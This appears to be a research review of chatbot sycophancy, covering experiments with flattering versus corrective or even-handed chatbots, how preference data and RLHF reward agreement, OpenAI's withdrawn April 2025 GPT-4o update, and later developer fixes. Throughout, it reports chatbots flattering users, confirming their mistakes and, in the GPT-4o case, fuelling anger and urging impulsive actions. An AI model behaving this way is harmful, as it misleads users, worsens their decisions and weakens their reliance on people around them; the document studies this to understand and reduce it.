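In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two faulty programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each program contained four planted errors, such as a failure to put the data on a common scale. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work with a chatbot. Every student used a flattering chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other, in varying order, so the researchers could compare the two chatbots' effects on the same student.

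Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. A separate model with the solutions read each question and listed the student's likely misconceptions. Both chatbots received this list, but only the flattering one was also instructed to support the student's beliefs. The corrective chatbot was not instructed to disagree, but the list made it better at spotting mistakes than an ordinary assistant would be.

The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one each student closed. Students closed 49% of the gap on average with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the flattering one, which was not significantly different from no improvement. They asked misguided questions and followed the chatbot's advice about equally often with both chatbots, but the advice differed. Over-reliance, in which a student acted on their own misconception after the chatbot confirmed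 it, made up 47% of interactions with the flattering chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. One student said "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot" to explain why they had spent several messages fixing irrelevant code.

Bo and colleagues also had students rate twelve statements about each program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after the chat. They scored confidence in a correct belief as positive and confidence in a wrong one as negative. Average scores improved with the corrective chatbot but not with the flattering one, mainly because only the corrective chatbot weakened wrong beliefs. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the effect would not have shown up in a simple count of right answers. Flattery also seemed to do less harm to students who used AI often, though this evidence comes from very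 few people.

#### Liking and noticing

Students did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. They rated the corrective one higher for suggesting alternatives and keeping them engaged, and thought they had improved the program more with it. With only 24 students, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large differences, so flattery may have made the chatbot slightly more or less popular. But the students' ratings gave little sign that one chatbot had been far more useful than the other.

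In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 described no difference related to flattery, and 12 of those noticed no difference at all. Some blamed themselves for the flattering chatbot's failings. One thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open enough questions. The corrective chatbot rightly told one student that their model was overfitting, meaning that it had learned quirks of its training data. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

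#### Errors that come back as advice

An assistant may repeat users' mistakes even when it hasn't been told to flatter them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their value for survival, discuss the ranking with an unmodified GPT-4o and then revise it. The researchers scored the rankings against those of experts. People whose first rankings included more items that the experts had left out also received advice that included more such items. The more of their own errors the advice repeated, the worse their final rankings were.

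These are correlations in a preliminary study, and people and language models may independently choose some of the same wrong items. Asking GPT-4o for a ranking without showing it the user's would show how many errors it makes on its own. Koyuturk and colleagues also trained some participants to leave their assumptions out of their questions and ask for criticism. Afterwards, the assistant was less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had, but it repeated wrong items about as often overall, and final rankings did not improve significantly.

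### From puzzles to opinions

A participant who has just guessed a rule about even numbers has little reason to defend it. Batista and Griffiths accept that political and social beliefs may be harder to shift because people hold them more firmly. But they suggest that flattery could have a stronger effect on these beliefs, because companies train models heavily to avoid giving offence on such topics.

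The Bayesian argument applies to the factual part of an opinion, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment in a particular city, but not to how much a lost job should count against higher pay for everyone else. Someone can also become surer of a political view by thinking harder about what they value, and researchers could not use an answer key to tell whether that extra certainty was a mistake.

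People discussing politics usually know that the other side has arguments, so they can notice when a chatbot leaves those arguments out. In the number game, a player who sees only 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 has nothing to remind them that 10-4-28 would also fit the rule.

People can seldom check political opinions against a right answer, and without that check they are slow to discover that an adviser is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with chatbots that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, they went along with a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate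 one 38%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but the researchers did not randomly assign it, so chatbots may have flattered most when people were already inclined to agree.

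## What users choose, and what weeks of use do

Most of the experiments so far ended after one conversation, but many people use the same chatbot for months. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies between January and April 2026 with 3,075 people in the United States, and the longest followed participants for three weeks. Participants talked to versions of GPT-4o about problems in their own lives, and the main comparison was between a flattering version and an even-handed one.

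### The support people want from friends

In one study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some then rated how important four kinds of support would be if they discussed it with someone close to them, and the others rated the same four for an AI system. In another study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the flattering or the even-handed chatbot and rated the support it gave them. The table shows the differences between the two groups in each study as Cohen's d.

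| Kind of support | Wanted from a close person rather than AI | Flattering vs even-handed chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence and clear next steps) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04, not significant | 0.07, not significant |

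People wanted emotional and esteem support mainly from other people, and the flattering chatbot had its largest advantage in those two kinds of support. For esteem support, the average person who used it gave a higher rating than about 77% of those who used the even-handed chatbot. But neither study included a conversation with a friend, so the studies don't show that the flattering chatbot was as supportive as a friend.

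A third study tested whether this support changes what people expect from friends. After talking to one of the two chatbots, 592 people imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26).

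Both effects are small, and participants reported what they expected, not what happened when they spoke to the friend. The even-handed chatbot might also have lowered the effort people expected, since it had already shown them how someone else could see the situation. Feeling finished with a problem isn't always harmful, but it is if the friend would have pointed out something the chatbot missed.

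### Three weeks of conversations

In the longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, even-handed or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations, four a week, about topics they picked from a list of 16. In each topic, someone was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical approval could do harm, so the effects might be smaller in ordinary use.

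People felt more understood by the flattering chatbot than by either of the others. They also found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. Over the three weeks, people came to feel slightly more understood by both the flattering and the even-handed chatbot, and this rating rose faster for the flattering one. The other ratings taken after each conversation stayed level or declined a little. These results give no sign that people quickly tire of flattery, at least in an ordinary conversational tone.

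The next table compares the flattering chatbot with the even-handed one on broader outcomes.

| Outcome | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close people over AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 vs 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| How much more understood people felt by others than by the AI | 0.13 vs 0.56 points | 0.25 |
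| Time spent with others | Not significant | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | Not significant | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | Not significant | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Not significant | 0.06 |
| Rating oneself above specific people one knows | Not significant | 0.11 |

By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. But the difference from the even-handed group was modest, averaging 0.37 points. That would happen if 37 people in every 100 narrowed their preference for friends and family by one point and the rest didn't change.

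Ibrahim and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate what explained the effect on advice-seeking. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of it, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48% and good mood for 34%. These add up to more than 100% because they overlap. For example, someone who feels understood will usually find the conversation helpful too. Greater certainty did not explain the effect.

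Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction with social life to comparison; it did not come from seeing less of other people. People usually feel better understood by those around them than by a chatbot, but flattery almost removed that difference, which may have made friends and relatives seem less understanding than before. The mediation analysis fits this account, but the researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt. A bad week with family, for example, might have made someone feel both less understood by them and less satisfied with their social life.

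The satisfaction result also depends on which groups are compared. The difference between the two chatbots would look the same if flattery left satisfaction unchanged and the even-handed chatbot raised it, perhaps by helping people see a quarrel from the other side. Comparing both groups with the people who used no chatbot can show whether flattery itself changed satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so this result needs replication more than the advice-seeking result does.

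#### Who dropped out

Of the people assigned to a chatbot, 15.7% did not complete all twelve conversations, while 10% of the group without one did not complete the first and last surveys. The chatbot groups faced a stricter standard, since missing even one conversation counted as not completing. Dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, so the results are unlikely to have arisen because people who hated being challenged left.

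Participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, whereas a customer who finds an assistant annoying can close it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that users tolerate challenge as readily as flattery.

The effects were not concentrated among people with few friends, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. This matters because the most publicised cases of harm from flattery involve people in severe distress. But an experiment of this size can miss moderate differences between subgroups, and the average effect on ordinary participants is a poor guide to the effect on someone in a crisis.

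### Where the results conflict with single conversations

Three of these findings seem to contradict earlier experiments. Rathje and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people more certain of their political views and raised their opinion of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues found neither effect when they compared the flattering chatbot with the even-handed one. In another preregistered study, with 1,099 people, they found that discussing a conflict once with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

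The difference in certainty could come entirely from the comparison groups. Rathje and colleagues' control group chatted about cats and dogs, which gave them nothing new to think about on gun control. Ibrahim and colleagues' even-handed group spent the whole conversation on their own problem, and thinking a problem through can make people surer even if nobody agrees with them. Conlon and Schwardmann's default assistant made people surer of their decisions while moving them away from their first inclination. If a flattering and an even-handed chatbot both raise certainty by 4 points, the flattering one will appear to raise it by 4 points compared with a chat about pets, but not at all compared with the even-handed chatbot.

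Participants felt more certain with the flattering chatbot than with the challenging one, but the even-handed group suggests that much of the difference came from the challenge. With only the first two groups, the result would have looked like evidence that flattery increases certainty.

The single-conversation study in which people rated the flattering chatbot higher for certainty (d = 0.39) is consistent with the three-week result. Its certainty question was about a kind of support the chatbot gave, while the three-week study asked how sure people were of their own perspective. People can credit an adviser with setting out clear next steps and still doubt their own view.

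Timing may explain the difference in self-ratings. Rathje and colleagues asked people to rate themselves straight after a conversation, when they might still have felt flattered. Ibrahim and colleagues compared surveys from the beginning and end of the three weeks, which would not necessarily pick up a brief lift in mood. The significance level they report implies a margin of error of about 0.1, so the lasting effect on self-ratings is unlikely to exceed a d of about 0.17.

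The conflicting results on blame matter most, because the finding by Cheng and colleagues that flattery makes people feel more in the right has attracted the most public attention. They compared the flattering chatbot with one that treated every user as morally wrong, so much of the difference could have come from criticism making people think worse of their own behaviour.

Rivalry between research teams is unlikely to explain the different results, since Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee helped to run both sets of experiments. But the experiments did not measure identical outcomes, which could explain the difference. A woman can feel entirely justified in skipping her sister's party without blaming her sister for being hurt, so flattery could make her feel more justified without changing how much she blames her sister. Low statistical power is a weaker explanation, because if the 1,099 people were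 split evenly between two chatbots, the study would have had about a 90% chance of detecting even a small effect (d = 0.2).

The right comparison depends on what the chatbot replaces. The even-handed chatbot is the better comparison for a company deciding whether to remove approving language from its assistant, while a conversation that includes criticism is the better one for someone who would otherwise have talked to a frank friend. Ibrahim and colleagues also analysed the advice itself and found that the flattering chatbot's was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots'. People may therefore act on worse advice even if they don't blame anyone more after one conversation.

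### Choosing between three unlabelled chatbots

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, called Models A, B and C, in random order. They then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot. The reported significance test implies that the other two got 25.0% and 20.4%. It is unclear from the test which of them came second, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

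In an old dispute, Byrne argued that agreement attracts people, while Rosenbaum argued that disagreement repels them and agreement adds little. If Rosenbaum were right, the even-handed chatbot should have been about as popular as the flattering one. It was less than half as popular, which favours Byrne's view. However, removing approving language from the even-handed chatbot's replies may have made them sound flat, and people may have disliked that more than they missed the approval.

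People who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they cited the usefulness of the advice as a reason. People may therefore choose different chatbots because they want different things from the conversation, and nearly half wanted something other than flattery.

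The result agrees with Rathje and colleagues, whose participants chose flattering chatbots over disagreeable ones, and with Cheng and colleagues, whose participants were more willing to return to a flattering AI. It seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that people were, if anything, slightly less willing to have the more flattering chatbot again. But their study compared it with a default assistant that already agreed with people most of the time, and their participants wanted help with practical tasks. People discussing a personal problem seem to want some approval, but not necessarily more than a default assistant already gives.

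Some developers let users pick a personality for their assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this will reduce flattery, because most of their participants picked the flattering model when they had the choice. But the participants didn't know how the three models differed. Users might choose differently if a menu described one option as "agrees with you whatever you say", and the researchers suggest testing whether such transparency helps.

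### Preferences as training data

Choices like these also shape how chatbots behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a preference model to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant can learn to agree with its users.

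Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on data that the AI company Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted this equation to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

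Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight people give that feature. If two replies are equal on everything, the sum is 0 and A wins half the time. If they differ only in a feature with a weight of 0.24, the reply that has more of it wins 56% of the time.

No feature changed the probability that people would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but people also preferred truthful responses. The data therefore favoured both agreeing with users and correcting them.

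Agreement and accuracy conflict when a user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts containing 266 misconceptions and had the preference model for Anthropic's Claude 2 compare an agreeing reply with a correct one. The model rated the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates its preference for flattery, because the agreeing replies were longer and the researchers had picked each as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, although it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so convincing errors may have misled them even if they didn't prefer flattery.

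Reinforcement learning against this preference model increased some forms of flattery but not others. The assistant already flattered users before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

Researchers at Meta revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a larger sample of the same Anthropic data and two other datasets. Their grader distinguished agreement with sound claims from agreement with mistaken ones. In the table, the gap is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

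| Collection | More agreeable reply preferred | Replies equally agreeable | Less agreeable reply preferred | Overall gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

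The largest gap in the table is for mistaken moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. The other two collections come from paid raters, and those for Community Alignment came from five countries. The gap may be larger in Arena because its users were receiving the approval themselves, while a rater playing a role is closer to an onlooker. But the collections also differ in their questions and models, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason.

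### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change seemed beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

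Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

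OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

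This account comes from the company responsible, which has not published the ratings. It shows that favourable user tests did not prevent the release of a model the company judged too flattering. It remains unknown whether users liked the update for its flattery or for its other changes.

### What an A/B test of approval can show

The trial with a small group of users was an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people used the product.

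Such a test is a randomised experiment and has some advantages over those run by academics. The users are real customers with their own questions, and most don't know they are being compared with other users, so they are unlikely to give the answers they think researchers want. Suppose each group rates 1,000 replies, and 80% of the ratings are thumbs-up for the old version and 84% for the new one. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the company can reasonably conclude that the update raised approval.

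Higher approval ratings for a new version of a chatbot don't show that its answers improved. If the new version encourages a man who wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine, he may well press thumbs-up, and his rating counts the same as one from someone who got a correct answer about tax. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, students rated the flattering and corrective chatbots about equally, although one helped them fix much more of the program than the other.

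Average approval can also hide harm to a few people. If an update slightly pleases 99% of users and reinforces the delusions of the other 1%, average approval rises. Ratings come only from users who choose to give them, and someone put off by flattery may leave without rating anything.

Running the test for longer would solve only part of the problem. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, users of the flattering chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the even-handed one did, but were less satisfied with their social interactions. Chat records and ratings would not show this, so a company would have to ask users about their lives outside the product, as the researchers did.

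The limitation comes from measuring approval, and an A/B test can measure other things. A company can randomly assign users to two versions and count harmful replies instead of thumbs-up. It can also have experts or another model grade a sample of each version's answers for accuracy.

### What developers have changed since

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery because users prefer it and it increases engagement. After the GPT-4o episode, however, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, and give more weight to its testers' impressions.

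By August 2026 OpenAI was advertising correction as a feature, telling users in the Japanese edition of *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that the updated model offers useful corrections when simply agreeing would not help. The safety report for the same update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has sections on mental health, false statements and health advice but none devoted to sycophancy, so outsiders can't use it to check how much the model's flattery has fallen.

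The safety report does show OpenAI using live experiments to look for harm. In simulated conversations about self-harm with deliberately difficult users, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with the new one. Live experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies on the subject. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed. One reason may be that the two tests measure different things. OpenAI's earlier safety report on GPT-5.1 explained that live measurements show how common a problem is in actual use, while its simulated tests concentrate on conversations close to the worst case.

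For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used an automated classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its assistant, Claude, what they should do. The classifier rated Claude as sycophantic in 9% of all these conversations and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back, compared with 9% when the user did not.

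The company then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways people push back. During training, Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, rather than by users' approval. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions and also improved on other subjects.

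Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. Its test also used conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had already given sycophantic replies. This makes the test demanding, but it may exaggerate progress. A new model that failed just as often, but in different conversations, would seem better on this test.

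Replacing human raters with a model does not guarantee less flattery, either. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the Meta researchers trained a small model with automated judges that rewarded values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, which they had chosen as likely to favour agreement. Models whose judges emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges played them down. When the researchers picked values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so the effect depends heavily on what the judge is told to reward.

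An assistant's behaviour also depends on the information it has about the user, not just on its training. The same researchers found that, across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots started each of the twelve conversations with no memory of the earlier ones. An assistant that remembers months of a user's complaints about her husband could be more likely to take her side, and she might feel even better understood.
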